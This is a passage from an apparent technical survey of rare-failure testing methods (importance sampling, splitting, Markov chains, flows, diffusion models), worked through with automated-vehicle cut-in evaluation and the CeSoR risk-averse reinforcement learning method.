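A fairer test is whether a network trained on the old outcomes can predict the new ones. One measure is the chance that the network scores a random failure higher than a random pass, which would be 50% for guessing. Indago's classifier achieved 68% to 71% on the three tasks, so the old failures contained useful information. But when the car had to park in slots absent from the training data, the figure fell to 43%, slightly worse than guessing.

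Xu and colleagues' own method, DreamTest, trains a world model, a network that predicts an episode step by step. It scored 80% to 83% on the three tasks and 63% on the unseen slots. Xu and colleagues then gave each method 50 simulator runs and counted only failures that weren't already in the log. The best version of DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 with the humanoid and 12.2 in driving, compared with 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 for the best competing combinations.

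The case for starting a search from known failures is also weaker when only new failures are counted. With a single classifier, Indago's search found more new failures than ranking did in parking (4.8 against 2.0) and driving (5.7 against 4.2), but slightly fewer with the humanoid (10.8 against 11.6).

A more accurate predictor can make such a search narrower. In driving, Xu and colleagues combined DreamTest with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines recorded failures. The combination produced 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33 of them were exact copies of failures in the log. Ranking new candidates with the same predictor gave 12.2 new failures and about four times as many kinds of behaviour. Xu and colleagues suggest that the accurate scores kept the search close to crashes it already had, while noisier predictors let it move further from them.

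Reusing old failures can also be slower than training from scratch. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, trained an adversary that steers a pedestrian into the path of a car with a blind spot. As the blind spot shrank over ten versions of the car, reusing earlier adversaries sometimes cut the number of training steps more than tenfold. In a grid game whose versions failed in very different ways, reuse took more steps than training from scratch until Corso and Kochenderfer added a learned translation between versions.

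### Kernel density proposals

A kernel density proposal stores the failures found so far and puts a small bump of probability on each. For failures X₁, …, Xₙ in d dimensions it is

g(x) = (1 / (n hᵈ)) Σ K((x − Xᵢ) / h),

where K is usually a standard Gaussian density and h sets the width of the bumps. To draw from it, the tester picks a stored failure at random and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation h.

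For the two clusters of dangerous draws at −4 and +4, a kernel proposal with width h = 0.3 has a peak at each cluster and almost nothing between them. At h = 4, the peaks merge into one around 0, much like the single Gaussian that failed earlier. If h is too small, failures that fall between the kernels get enormous weights. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) points out that the width matters much more than the exact shape of the kernels.

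The method assumes that undiscovered failures lie close to known ones. In the example with failures beyond ±3, suppose all the stored failures are above 3. With h = 0.3, any draw below −3 would be at least 20 widths from the nearest stored failure. The repeating hexadecimal codes are a harder case. Changing any one digit of 3A7F3A7F gives a safe code, so a proposal that changes single digits of known failures would produce mostly safe codes.

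Kernel proposals also need far more data as the number of variables grows. *Nonparametric Partial Importance Sampling for Financial Derivative Pricing* (2008) shows that the mean squared error shrinks like N^(−4/(4 + d)) for N samples and d variables. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 18 times as many samples for one variable and a million times as many for 20. That paper therefore applies the nonparametric step to at most three variables at a time. *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2017) puts the limit at about four and suggests that a parametric proposal may be better beyond that, even if it can never match the ideal.

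### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting doesn't need a proposal density. The tester chooses a danger score and a series of thresholds leading up to failure. Whenever a run reaches a threshold, the tester copies its current state and continues each copy with new random numbers from the nominal distribution. The failure probability is the product of the probabilities of getting from one threshold to the next.

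With five thresholds and a one-in-ten chance of passing each, the failure probability is 10⁻⁵. If 1,000 runs start at each stage, and all states at a threshold are about equally dangerous, the relative error is about 21%. Plain simulation would need about 2.2 million complete runs for the same precision.

This works only if the score rises on the way to failure. Consider an invented example in which an automated car follows a lorry at 30 metres. The danger score is how close the car is to the lorry, with thresholds at 20, 10, 5 and 0 metres. The car can crash in two ways:

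- The car comes too close. One run in ten gets within 20 metres, one in ten of those gets within 10, and so on. The probability of a crash is 10⁻⁴.
- The car falls too far behind. One run in ten drops back beyond 50 metres, one in ten of those beyond 70, then 90, then 110. At that distance the sensor loses the lorry, so the car speeds up and always hits it. The probability is again 10⁻⁴.

In the first stage, about 100 of 1,000 runs come within 20 metres, and the tester copies them. About 100 others fall back beyond 50 metres, and about ten of these get beyond 70. Their scores have dropped, so the tester discards them when they end, although copying them would have led to the second kind of crash. There is a 90% chance that no run reaches 110 metres in this stage, in which case the estimate is about 10⁻⁴, half the true value.

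If one run gets that far, it crosses all the thresholds at full speed, and its copies soon outnumber the rest. The estimate then rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻³, more than five times the true value. The estimate is right on average over many experiments, but five repetitions would all miss the second crash about 60% of the time. A score that measured the distance from 30 metres in either direction would find both crashes, but the tester would have to suspect that falling behind is dangerous to choose it.

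The splitting estimates in Arief and colleagues' two-dimensional test were also too low. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1998) showed in *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* that thresholds have to be consistent with the most likely path to failure. Even with well-chosen thresholds, the method is often not asymptotically optimal.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to text. They generate many replies at once and periodically move the sampling budget to unfinished replies that look more likely to end in failure. They read the danger score from the model's internal activity, so they don't need to train a separate proposal. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain simulation. A harmful reply with a harmless-looking opening would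 pose the same problem as the car that falls behind.

### Markov chain methods

A Markov chain method starts from a known failure and explores its surroundings. At each step it makes a small random change to the condition and runs the system again. If the system doesn't fail, the chain stays where it is. If it does fail, the chain moves with probability

min(1, f(new) / f(old)),

provided that a change and its reverse are equally likely. A chain that can reach every failure will in the long run visit failures in proportion to their nominal probability. It therefore draws from the ideal proposal, whatever its shape.

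A chain can take too long to get from one failure region to another. In the example with failures beyond ±3, a chain at 3.3 can't pass through the safe values in between, so it has to cross in one jump. If its steps have standard deviation 0.5, the chance of a jump below −3 is about 10⁻³⁶. A standard deviation of 6 would let it cross in about 2% of attempts. With 20 variables, however, steps that large nearly always end at a safe or very improbable condition, so the chain hardly moves. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) warns that these methods can take many iterations to find every way of failing.

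Using many proposals in parallel helps only if they stay spread out. Miller, Corcoran and Schneider (2021), in *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo*, compared ways of moving 25 Gaussian proposals on a test problem with four failure regions. When each proposal took its next centre from its own draws, the relative error was 5.4%. When the 25 new centres were selected from all the draws pooled together, it was 66%, probably because some regions lost all their proposals. Plain simulation with the same 50,000 runs would have had an error of about 9.5%.

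Their own method, CE-PMC, had an error of only 2.3%. Helal and Elvira later found that it missed regions, but they gave it at most six proposals.

### Normalising flows and diffusion models

A normalising flow is a neural network that turns a Gaussian draw z into a condition x = T(z) by a reversible transformation. Because the transformation is reversible, the tester can calculate the density of the result,

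g(x) = φ(z) / |det(∂T/∂z)|,

where φ is the Gaussian density and the determinant measures how much T stretches space around z. This gives the weight that importance sampling needs. With enough layers, T can bend a Gaussian into a crescent or a thin curved sheet, which a few Gaussian components would cover badly.

Separate failure regions are harder for a flow, because a continuous reversible transformation can't split a Gaussian into two separate pieces, so some probability always remains between them. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) addresses this by using several flows and pushing them apart. As with Gaussian mixtures, some draws still have to land in each region before a flow can learn it.

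A flow can also learn the nominal distribution. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) starts from a pre-trained flow and adapts the proposal over the latent variable z instead of the sample x. The flow's Jacobian determinant then cancels out of the importance weight, and the proposal can come from a simple Gaussian family.

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a realistic sample by removing the noise in many small steps. Calculating a sample's probability density under the model usually takes a lot of computation, so the model is easier to use for finding failures than for estimating how probable they are.

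*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method in four driving scenarios. In the north scenario, the cross-entropy method drew too few failures from two outer regions and too many from a rare one in the middle. Coverage, the share of real failures with a generated one nearby, was 0.90 for the diffusion model and 0.48 for the cross-entropy method in this scenario.

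This comparison took its real failures from plain simulation, so it can't show how well the model covers failures too rare for plain simulation to find. Coverage was also uneven. For what appear to be the same models, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports a coverage of only 0.43 in the west scenario. In three of the four scenarios, the failure rate of the generated samples was below 2%. The paper also presents a faster version of the model, which it suggests may produce a smaller, less diverse set of likely failures.

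### Why black-box search needs an assumption

Each of these methods can miss a failure region, for different reasons. So can every method that learns about a system only by running it. To see why, suppose the tester can run the system n times and may choose each run with any algorithm, using all the results so far.

1. Divide the conditions into m parts, each with nominal probability 1/m, and consider a system that never fails. The n runs average n/m per part, so at least one part receives n/m runs or fewer on average. The chance that it receives any run at all is therefore at most n/m.
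2. Now change the system so that it fails everywhere in that part and nowhere else. Until a run lands there, all the results are the same as before, so the algorithm makes the same choices. It misses the failure region with probability at least 1 − n/m.

If the possible conditions are divided into a million equally likely parts, then for every algorithm limited to 10,000 runs there is some part that it will miss at least 99% of the time. Plain simulation finds any given part with probability 0.995%, close to the 1% that is the most any algorithm can guarantee. If the system also has known failures, the same argument applies to a further region hidden among the safe conditions. A danger score helps only if it starts to change outside the hidden region.

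With a suitable assumption about the failure set, a search can be guaranteed to find failures. Suppose two variables each range from 0 to 1, and the tester knows that every failure region contains a square of side 0.1 parallel to the axes. A grid of 81 tests will then find a failure in every region. With 20 variables, the corresponding grid has about 10¹⁹ points. Deep-PrAE also requires such an assumption, monotonicity, which rules out a small failure region surrounded by safe conditions.

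In a new system, failures are unlikely to be concentrated where a particular algorithm doesn't search, which explains why these methods often find failures so much faster than plain simulation. This becomes less true after developers have used the same search for several rounds and fixed what it found, because the remaining failures are the ones the search tends to miss.

### What a flexible proposal can find

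Flexible proposals can still correct errors caused by the shape of a parametric family. In the hexadecimal example, no proposal that draws each digit independently could concentrate on all the repeating codes. Given enough failing codes, a network that generates one digit at a time can learn that the fifth digit must equal the first, and so on. It could then produce repeating codes that were not in its training data.

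Such methods also find combinations of the modelled variables that a tester might not think of. Biagiola and Tonella describe how a car might park beside another vehicle but fail if it also starts out facing the opposite way. In Xu and colleagues' parking task, each condition consists of 24 numbers, and random testing found 0.5 new failures in 50 runs, far fewer than DreamTest found. DeepMind reports that adversarial testing may also uncover different kinds of behaviour than random testing does.

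But the 24 numbers describe only the target slot, the car's starting position and heading, and which of the 20 slots are occupied. Biagiola and Tonella require every generated condition to satisfy the same constraints as the training episodes. Xu and colleagues also tested starting positions outside the original range, but they used the same 24 numbers. Even a more flexible network couldn't produce a pedestrian behind the car or a patch of ice in the target slot.

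## Cut-in lane changes described by three variables

Someone had to choose the variables that describe a scenario before the parking tests could begin. Accelerated evaluation, a method for testing automated vehicles in simulation, shows how researchers make that choice. Its developers started with recordings of real traffic and reduced each one to three variables. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, believed they were the first to create such tests with importance sampling and the cross-entropy method. In their earlier work, they had tuned the proposal by hand.

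### From a recording to three numbers

The hazard is a cut-in, in which a human driver changes lanes and ends up close in front of the automated car. The recordings came from 98 sedans that people drove as usual in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with equipment that tracked lane markings and the distance to other vehicles. They contained 403,581 lane changes. Zhao and colleagues described each one by its state at the moment the other car crossed the lane marking:

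- v, the speed of the car that cuts in (the lead car);
- R, the gap between its rear and the front of the automated car;
- TTC, the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A gap of 20 metres that closes at 5 metres per second gives 4 seconds.

They fitted their model only to the 173,692 lane changes in which the gap was closing, and kept the lead car's speed constant during each simulated lane change. Under that assumption, leaving out the other lane changes does little harm, because in those the lead car is pulling away. But on a real road, a driver can cut in at high speed and then brake.

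Short gaps (R) and short times to collision (TTC) are dangerous, so Zhao and colleagues worked with 1/R and 1/TTC, which put the most dangerous cut-ins in the upper tail. After comparing 17 standard distributions, they chose a Pareto distribution for 1/R and an exponential one for 1/TTC, with a mean that depends on the lead car's speed. They treated R and TTC as independent at any given speed because the recordings showed little connection between them.

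The simulated car had adaptive cruise control and an emergency brake modelled on that of a 2011 Volvo V60. A run counted as a crash if the gap fell below zero.

### Tilting towards a crash

Tilting an exponential distribution only changes its mean. In each round of the cross-entropy method, the new mean of 1/TTC is the weighted average of 1/TTC over the crashes in that round. If the nominal mean is 0.1 per second and the search raises it to 0.5, cut-ins with less than a second to collision become about 3,000 times as common, and one with exactly a second left has a weight of about 0.0017.

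For the gap, Zhao and colleagues replaced the Pareto distribution with a similar exponential distribution, which they then tilted. An exponential tail is thinner than a Pareto tail, so the weights grow quickly as the gap shrinks. The weights stay finite because the model excludes gaps below 0.1 metres.

The search also showed which variable mattered for each type of event. For conflicts, in which the automated car comes within about 9 metres of the lead car's rear, it changed the distribution of the gap but barely changed that of the time to collision. For crashes, it mainly changed the distribution of the time to collision, because the emergency brake responds to that variable.

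Zhao and colleagues report that the method was 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than simulated ordinary driving, measured in miles. Only part of this speedup came from importance sampling. For conflicts, the overall factor was about 2,800, but importance sampling cut the number of simulated lane changes only from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The rest came from skipping the miles between lane changes.

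### Pieces instead of single curves

A single curve fitted to all the recordings mostly reflects ordinary driving, since ordinary driving supplies nearly all the data, and it can fit the dangerous tail badly. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, therefore divided the range of each variable into intervals and fitted a separate distribution to each:

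f(x) = Σ πᵢ fᵢ(x),

where fᵢ is zero outside interval i and πᵢ is the interval's share of the probability. For 1/TTC, they used a mixture of two normal distributions for ordinary values and an exponential for the tail.

The proposal tilts each piece separately and can also change the piece's probability. The pieces are disjoint, unlike the overlapping Gaussians in earlier mixtures, so each draw can be traced to one piece. The refit sets each piece's probability to its share of the weighted crashes. This proposal can also concentrate probability in the middle of the range, whereas a single tilt can only move it towards one end.

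Huang and colleagues continued each test until the half-width of an 80% confidence interval was 20% of the estimate.

| | Single distributions | Piecewise mixtures | Plain simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4 | 18 | none |
| Runs for the cross-entropy search | 30,000 | 24,000 | none |
| Runs for the final estimate | 12,320 | 7,840 | 55 million |
| Total runs | 42,320 | 31,840 | 55 million |

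The piecewise family reduced the number of runs needed for the final estimate by 36%, but the total number of runs by only 25%. Huang and colleagues describe it as 7,000 times faster than plain simulation, but it is about 1,700 times faster when the search is included.

Both families gave similar estimates of the crash probability, about 7.4 in ten million per lane change, so the richer family mainly saved time. In Arief and colleagues' two-dimensional test, by contrast, changing from one Gaussian to two corrected a 50% error. A likely reason for the difference is that the most dangerous cut-ins here all lie in the same direction, towards a short time to collision, so a single tilt can reach them.

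Agreement between two proposals is still weaker evidence than agreement with plain simulation. Zhao and colleagues ran plain simulation for comparison in 2016, but the table's figure of 55 million runs was calculated. The mileage in the 2016 paper implies a crash probability of about 6.7 in a million, nine times the 2017 figure. The simulated car or the fitted distributions may have changed in between, but the papers' results alone can't rule out that both 2017 proposals missed some crashes.

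Huang, Lam and Zhao (2017), in *An Accelerated Testing Approach for Automated Vehicles with Background Traffic*, fitted the same three variables jointly because ignoring their dependence might cause errors. Their estimate was about 1.15 in a million (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.97), roughly 50% higher than the piecewise estimate. The model of ordinary traffic may therefore have mattered more here than the choice between the two families of proposals.

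### Safeguards set by hand

The piecewise search needed several manual rules. Each one contains an assumption about where crashes occur.

If no crash has occurred in a piece, the refit sets its share to zero, and the share stays at zero, like the frozen probabilities in De Boer and colleagues' example. Huang and colleagues suggest giving such pieces a minimum share, for example 0.01. This allows for crashes that may exist in the piece but have not been observed, though it treats them as unimportant. Like a small defensive share of nominal draws, the minimum keeps the estimator right on average but does not explore the piece well.

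The cross-entropy method can't move the boundaries between the pieces. When a round produced too few crashes and the tail piece already had the largest possible share, Huang and colleagues shifted the boundaries further into the tail. The shift made the estimate more precise for lead cars at 5 to 15 metres per second. The rule assumes the danger lies in short gaps and short times to collision. The researchers describe how to choose the boundaries systematically as an open question.

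They started the cross-entropy search from an event milder than a crash, in which the gap or the time to collision fell below a positive threshold. This assumes that near misses resemble crashes. The choice of near miss matters because crashes in the 2016 results depended mainly on the time to collision, whereas a search that counted only short gaps would begin by changing the gap distribution.

The joint model replaced the cross-entropy method with a monotonicity assumption like that of Deep-PrAE. If a cut-in causes a crash, so does any cut-in with a smaller v, R or TTC. This sounds obvious, but simple mechanics contradicts it for the gap. The closing speed is R/TTC, so the braking needed to avoid a crash is

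(R/TTC)² / (2R) = R / (2 TTC²).

With one second to collision, a gap of 10 metres requires braking at 5 metres per second squared, and a gap of 25 metres requires 12.5. The simulated emergency brake in the 2016 paper reaches 10, so the car can avoid the crash at 10 metres but not at 25. If the tester assumes that longer gaps are safer, a safe run at 10 metres would lead them to classify the more dangerous 25-metre cut-in as safe too. Using the closing speed instead of the gap would prevent this error.

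### Hazards without a coordinate

Several things that could turn a cut-in into a crash do not appear among the three variables:

- A pedestrian steps into the road.
- A second vehicle is following closely and hits the automated car when it brakes.
- A sensor fault hides the lead car for a second.
- The lead car brakes after it has cut in. (Arief and colleagues' car-following test did vary the lead car's acceleration.)
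- The road is icy. The emergency brake's 10 metres per second squared assumes good grip.

Changing the proposal family can't vary anything that the simulator keeps fixed. As long as a proposal covers the crashes, the importance weights cancel its effect on the average estimate. A single exponential, a piecewise mixture and a neural network would therefore all estimate the same risk, that of a cut-in on dry asphalt with working sensors and no other vehicles.

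Suppose a sensor fault occurs in one cut-in in 10,000 and causes a crash in 1% of those cases. It would add 10 crashes per ten million cut-ins, more than the whole estimate of 7.4. The test's estimate would still be 7.4, with the same narrow confidence interval. To include the fault, the tester would need a variable for it, a nominal probability, and a simulator that can show what the car does when the sensor fails.

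Zhao and colleagues write that their approach could extend to car-following, lane departure and pedestrian avoidance. Each extension would need its own variables and data.

### Wider sets of variables

Testers now usually distinguish several levels of scenario description. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a functional scenario is described in words, a logical scenario adds parameters, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter a value. The three-variable cut-in is a single logical scenario, and the cross-entropy method searches only within it. Recent work tries to add more logical scenarios or to generate traffic without a short list of parameters.

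In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) build test scenarios from crash reports collected by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The scenarios vary the type of road, the movements of both vehicles and whether there is a work zone. Language models turn the written accounts of crashes into simulator settings. In 20 test scenarios, the simulated car usually avoided other vehicles when driving straight but often hit the cones in work zones. A test that varies only the speeds of two cars can't reveal this weakness.

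Of 2,295 recorded crashes, 1,911 had a usable written account. From these, Parashar and Fan kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight, turning left or turning right, because the simulator could easily reproduce those movements. This left 235 crashes, nine of them in work zones, and excluded all lane changes.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California restricted Waymo's driverless cars in November 2026 after they repeatedly drove into active work zones on freeways. There is no evidence that Waymo trained or tested these cars by accelerated evaluation, so the incidents only illustrate a situation that the three variables can't describe.

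*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes CrashSim, a system that generates the complete paths of several vehicles. CrashSim starts from a recorded traffic scene. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, picks a vehicle that could become dangerous, and the system retrieves a similar real crash. A diffusion model then generates the paths, guided by that crash. The system produced more than 4,000 crashes and near misses, in which a driver may brake too late or swerve, as in real crashes.

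People still chose the recorded scenes and the list of crash types, which they took from an existing NHTSA classification. Lane-change crashes are overrepresented because the original scenes contain many vehicles in adjacent lanes. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Parashar and Fan weight their scenarios by nominal probability, so their tests show how a car fails but not how often.

*How corner is a corner case?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lets the tester request a level of risk instead of setting individual variables. A request for the 90th percentile should produce a future more dangerous than 90% of those that would naturally follow the same few moments of highway traffic. The generator came within five percentile points of the requested level in 1,422 of 1,440 requests. The ranking uses only the shortest time between two vehicles occupying the same spot, capped at four seconds. A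 car that hits a barrier with no other vehicle nearby would therefore receive the safest possible score.

Measures of coverage also depend on the chosen variables. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes pedestrian scenarios by five parameters and scores how much of their range the tests cover. A score near 1 doesn't measure coverage of a sixth parameter. Other researchers tag recorded scenarios and check how well the recordings cover the tags. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) notes that such checks rely on expert knowledge and can't detect unknown scenarios outside the tags.

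The same paper describes another approach, which treats types of scenario like balls in an urn and calculates how many recordings would probably include every type. If a type occurs once in 10,000 recordings, it takes about 30,000 recordings to have a 95% chance of capturing it at least once, and somebody must then recognise it as a new type.

Companies face the same difficulty. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine experts at nine companies in six countries. The companies keep adding scenarios from road data and generators, but the experts knew of no established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient. Two said they relied partly on engineering experience when the boundary was unclear. The sample is small, and seven of the nine experts came through the researchers' own contacts.

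## Agents trained on hazards chosen by the cross-entropy method

In the cut-in tests, the simulated car stayed the same while the proposal shifted towards the conditions that made it crash. A developer can also use such a proposal for training, so that an agent practises on dangerous conditions more often than it would normally meet them. The agent then changes after every round, and so do the conditions that are dangerous for it. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method of this kind, called CeSoR (cross-entropy soft risk), and tests it on a maze, a driving game and the management of a group of computer servers.

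### Training for the worst episodes

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average return, where the return is the total reward from one episode. An agent trained this way may accept a rare disaster in exchange for a small gain in every other episode. CeSoR instead maximises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes:

CVaR_α(R) = E[R | R ≤ q_α(R)],

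where q_α(R) is the α-quantile of the return R.

In the maze, the short path to the target crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes. The guard imposes an exponentially distributed penalty with a mean of 32 points. An agent that crosses therefore loses 6.4 points on average, which is less than it would lose by taking the extra steps on the long path. But in the worst 5% of crossings, the average penalty is 32(1 + ln 4), or about 76 points. The long path therefore gives the best CVaR at α = 5%, even though the short path gives the best average return.

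The standard way to train for CVaR is to run a batch of episodes, keep the worst fraction α, and make the actions in those episodes less likely. With 400 episodes and α = 1%, the agent learns from only four. Greenberg and colleagues prove that drawing episodes only from the worst fraction α would cut the variance of the update at least 100-fold at this α. Doing so requires the ideal proposal of importance sampling, with failure defined as a return at or below q_α.

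To approximate it, the sampler must be able to control some of the environment's variables, which are called the context. In the maze, these are the guard's presence and the fee. The context may cover all or only part of the environment's randomness, and the agent doesn't observe it directly. The sampler draws contexts from a parametric family D_φ, in which φ₀ gives the nominal distribution.

### The training loop

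Each training step uses 400 episodes. With the default settings, it works as follows:

1. Draw 80 contexts from the nominal distribution and 320 from the current proposal.
2. Run the agent once in each context and record the return.
3. Give each nominal draw the weight 1 and each proposal draw C the weight D_φ₀(C)/D_φ(C). Clip the weights to the range from 1/5 to 5.
4. Set a threshold q at the worst 20% of returns under the proposal, or at the estimated nominal α-quantile if that is higher. Refit the proposal by maximising Σ wᵢ ln D_φ(Cᵢ) over the episodes with returns of at most q.
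5. Update the agent on the episodes that fall below a separate threshold, described below. Each counts in proportion to its weight and to how far its return falls short.

The refit is the same as in De Boer and colleagues' procedure, but the target α-quantile rises as the agent improves, so the method re-estimates it at every step from the nominal draws. With α = 1%, 80 draws are very few for this, and the estimate is the worst return among them.

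The threshold in step 5 starts high enough to include every episode, then tightens over the first 80% of training until it includes only the worst fraction α. This gradual tightening is the "soft risk" in the method's name. In the driving game, which had 500 training steps, the agent was still learning from about the worst half of episodes at step 200.

Greenberg and colleagues added it because the standard method can ignore good strategies altogether. In the maze, the standard agent took the long path in up to half of its training episodes, but none of these episodes was among the worst 5%, so it learned only to avoid the guard. Soon it was reaching neither the guard nor the target in about 90% of its episodes, all with the same return of −32. Because the worst returns were all equal, the update was zero and learning stopped.

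### Reference samples and clipped weights

Greenberg and colleagues call the nominal draws reference samples. Without them, a proposal that had narrowed to one kind of context might miss another kind that became dangerous as the agent changed. Like the nominal share in a defensive mixture, reference samples can include any nominal context, but only at its nominal rate. Training in the driving game used 40,000 reference episodes, so a context that occurs once in a million episodes would have only a 4% chance of appearing among them.

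Reference samples vary the same variables as the proposal, over the same ranges. Greenberg and colleagues also require every member of the family to have the same support as the nominal distribution, meaning it can produce exactly the same contexts. This keeps the weights finite, but it also means that neither the proposal nor the reference samples can produce a context that the nominal model excludes.

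Clipping limits the influence of any one episode but biases the update. If the proposal makes a context 100 times as common, each draw should have a weight of 1/100, but clipping raises it to 1/5. Such weights would make an estimate of a failure probability far too high. In training, they make the agent more cautious about these contexts than their nominal probability justifies. The proof that CeSoR converges uses exact weights, so it doesn't cover the clipped version used in the experiments.

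### A proposal that returns to nominal

CeSoR learned the long path in the maze, with an average return of 2 overall and −7 over the worst 5% of episodes. An agent trained to maximize average return averaged 4 overall but −63 over its worst 5%. Neither the sampler nor soft risk was enough alone.

Early in training, the sampler raised the guard's costs. Once the agent had learned to avoid the short path, the proposal gradually moved back to the nominal distribution. When the guard no longer affects the return, the weighted bad episodes contain the guard as often as all episodes do, so refitting the proposal to them gives φ₀.

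A proposal can also return to nominal while the hazard still matters, as in the example of the repeating hexadecimal codes. A developer can't tell from the parameter φ alone whether the hazard still matters. In the maze, the developer could check by running the agent with the guard always present, but only if they knew that the guard was the hazard.

### The driving game

In the driving game, the agent follows another car for 30 seconds and has to stay close without hitting it. The lead car chooses one of five actions every 1.5 seconds, 20 times in all:

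| Action of the lead car | Nominal probability |
|---|---|
| Drive straight | 0.35 |
| Accelerate | 0.30 |
| Decelerate | 0.248 |
| Change lane | 0.10 |
| Emergency brake | 0.002 |

The agent receives the lead car's position and speed after a delay of 0.7 seconds. Only about 4% of nominal episodes contain an emergency brake. The sampler controls the probabilities of the five actions, and each refit sets them to the actions' weighted shares in the bad episodes.

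With α = 1%, CeSoR cut the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines. It kept a longer distance, used the accelerator and brake less often, and avoided the rare accidents that the agent trained for the average return still had. The sampler made lane changes and emergency brakes more frequent during training. For most of that time, the average return in its episodes was reasonably close to the nominal CVaR.

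The sampler can change how often each action occurs, but not the order of the actions, because it draws all 20 independently from the same five probabilities. Suppose the agent crashes only if the lead car accelerates twice, changes lane and then brakes hard, in four consecutive actions. There are 17 places in an episode where this sequence can start, so its nominal probability per episode is about

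17 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0003,

or one in 3,300. A fit to episodes that all contain the sequence would set the probabilities to 0.34 for accelerating, 0.13 for changing lane and 0.052 for emergency braking. The sequence would then appear in about 1.3% of episodes, or one in 76. That is 43 times the nominal rate, but 75 of every 76 episodes would still lack it. All 12 possible orders of the four actions would also be equally likely. A sampler that could make each action depend on the previous ones could include the sequence in every episode.

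In practice, the sampler would probably produce the sequence even less often. CeSoR fits the proposal to all bad episodes together, and this crash would make up at most about 3% of the worst 1%, so the fit would mostly reflect the rest.

### One peak in demand

In the server task, the agent decides how many servers to pay for during one hour. Requests normally arrive at three per second. Each second has a 1 in 259,200 chance of starting a sudden peak, or one peak every 72 hours on average. A peak doubles the arrival rate, which then gradually falls back to normal. The agent can add or remove one server each minute, and a new server takes two minutes to start.

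About 1.4% of hours contain a peak, so if an agent copes with normal demand, nearly all of its worst 1% of hours should contain a peak. Only about 0.7% of the hours with a peak have more than one. Greenberg and colleagues therefore wanted most training episodes to contain exactly one peak.

The sampler, however, controls only the chance of a peak in each second. The number of peaks in an hour then has a binomial distribution, which produces the following shares:

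| Average number of peaks | No peak | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

No setting gives exactly one peak in more than 37% of hours. Another family with a single parameter would fit much better. In that family, each hour would have an adjustable probability of containing one peak, which would occur at a randomly chosen second. Reference samples could still supply the rare hours with several peaks.

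Despite this misfit, CeSoR cut the CVaR cost by 44% compared with the agent trained for the average return and by 17% compared with standard CVaR training. The standard CVaR agent kept eight servers running all the time. The CeSoR agent usually kept five and added more when a peak came, so its average cost was 33% lower than the standard CVaR agent's and only 7% higher than that of the agent trained for the average return.

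Soft risk accounts for only part of the improvement. When Greenberg and colleagues repeated the experiment without the binomial sampler, both the CVaR and the average were worse, so the sampler helped even though it could not produce the distribution they wanted.

This may be because the agent had more practice with the hazard that mattered. In this task, half of each batch of 400 episodes came from the proposal and the other half were reference samples. If the proposal had reached an average of one peak, about 76 of the 400 episodes would have contained exactly one, roughly 14 times as many as the five or six expected from plain sampling. Many of the other episodes would have been less useful.

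Clipping also affects this task. With an average of one peak, an hour with two peaks has an exact weight of about 0.0005, but clipping raises it to 0.2, so the update counts such hours nearly 400 times too heavily. This should push the agent towards keeping more capacity in reserve.

### A failure that showed, and one that would not

Greenberg and colleagues varied the fraction of worst episodes used in the refit between 5% and 30%. Results in the maze and the driving game were similar throughout this range, but in the server task the sampler failed at 30%.

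A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every hour with a peak has a lower return than every hour without one, and the refit uses exact weights. Initially, the worst 30% of episodes include all the hours with a peak, but those hours make up less than 5% of the group. The refit raises the average number of peaks from 0.014 to about 0.05 and then hardly changes it, because the weights correct for the peaks the sampler has just added. If the refit uses the worst 20% instead, the average keeps rising, slowly at first, and reaches one after about a dozen refits. At that point, hours with a peak fill the worst 20%.

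The failure was easy to notice because the average return in the sampler's episodes stayed near the nominal average instead of falling towards the nominal CVaR. Greenberg and colleagues note that it was also easy to fix by using a smaller fraction.

This check shows whether the sampler reaches bad returns, but not whether it reaches every kind of bad episode. Suppose the sampler could also make a server crash, and a crash was as likely as a peak and lowered the return as much. A sampler that produced only peaks would match the nominal CVaR just as well as one that produced both. The reference samples would include some crashes, but comparing the averages would not reveal that the proposal had left them out.

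### What the test scores cover

Greenberg and colleagues trained and tested each agent on the same nominal model. The improvements of 28%, 44% and 17% therefore show that the method protects against hazards in that model, including ones that are rare under ordinary sampling.

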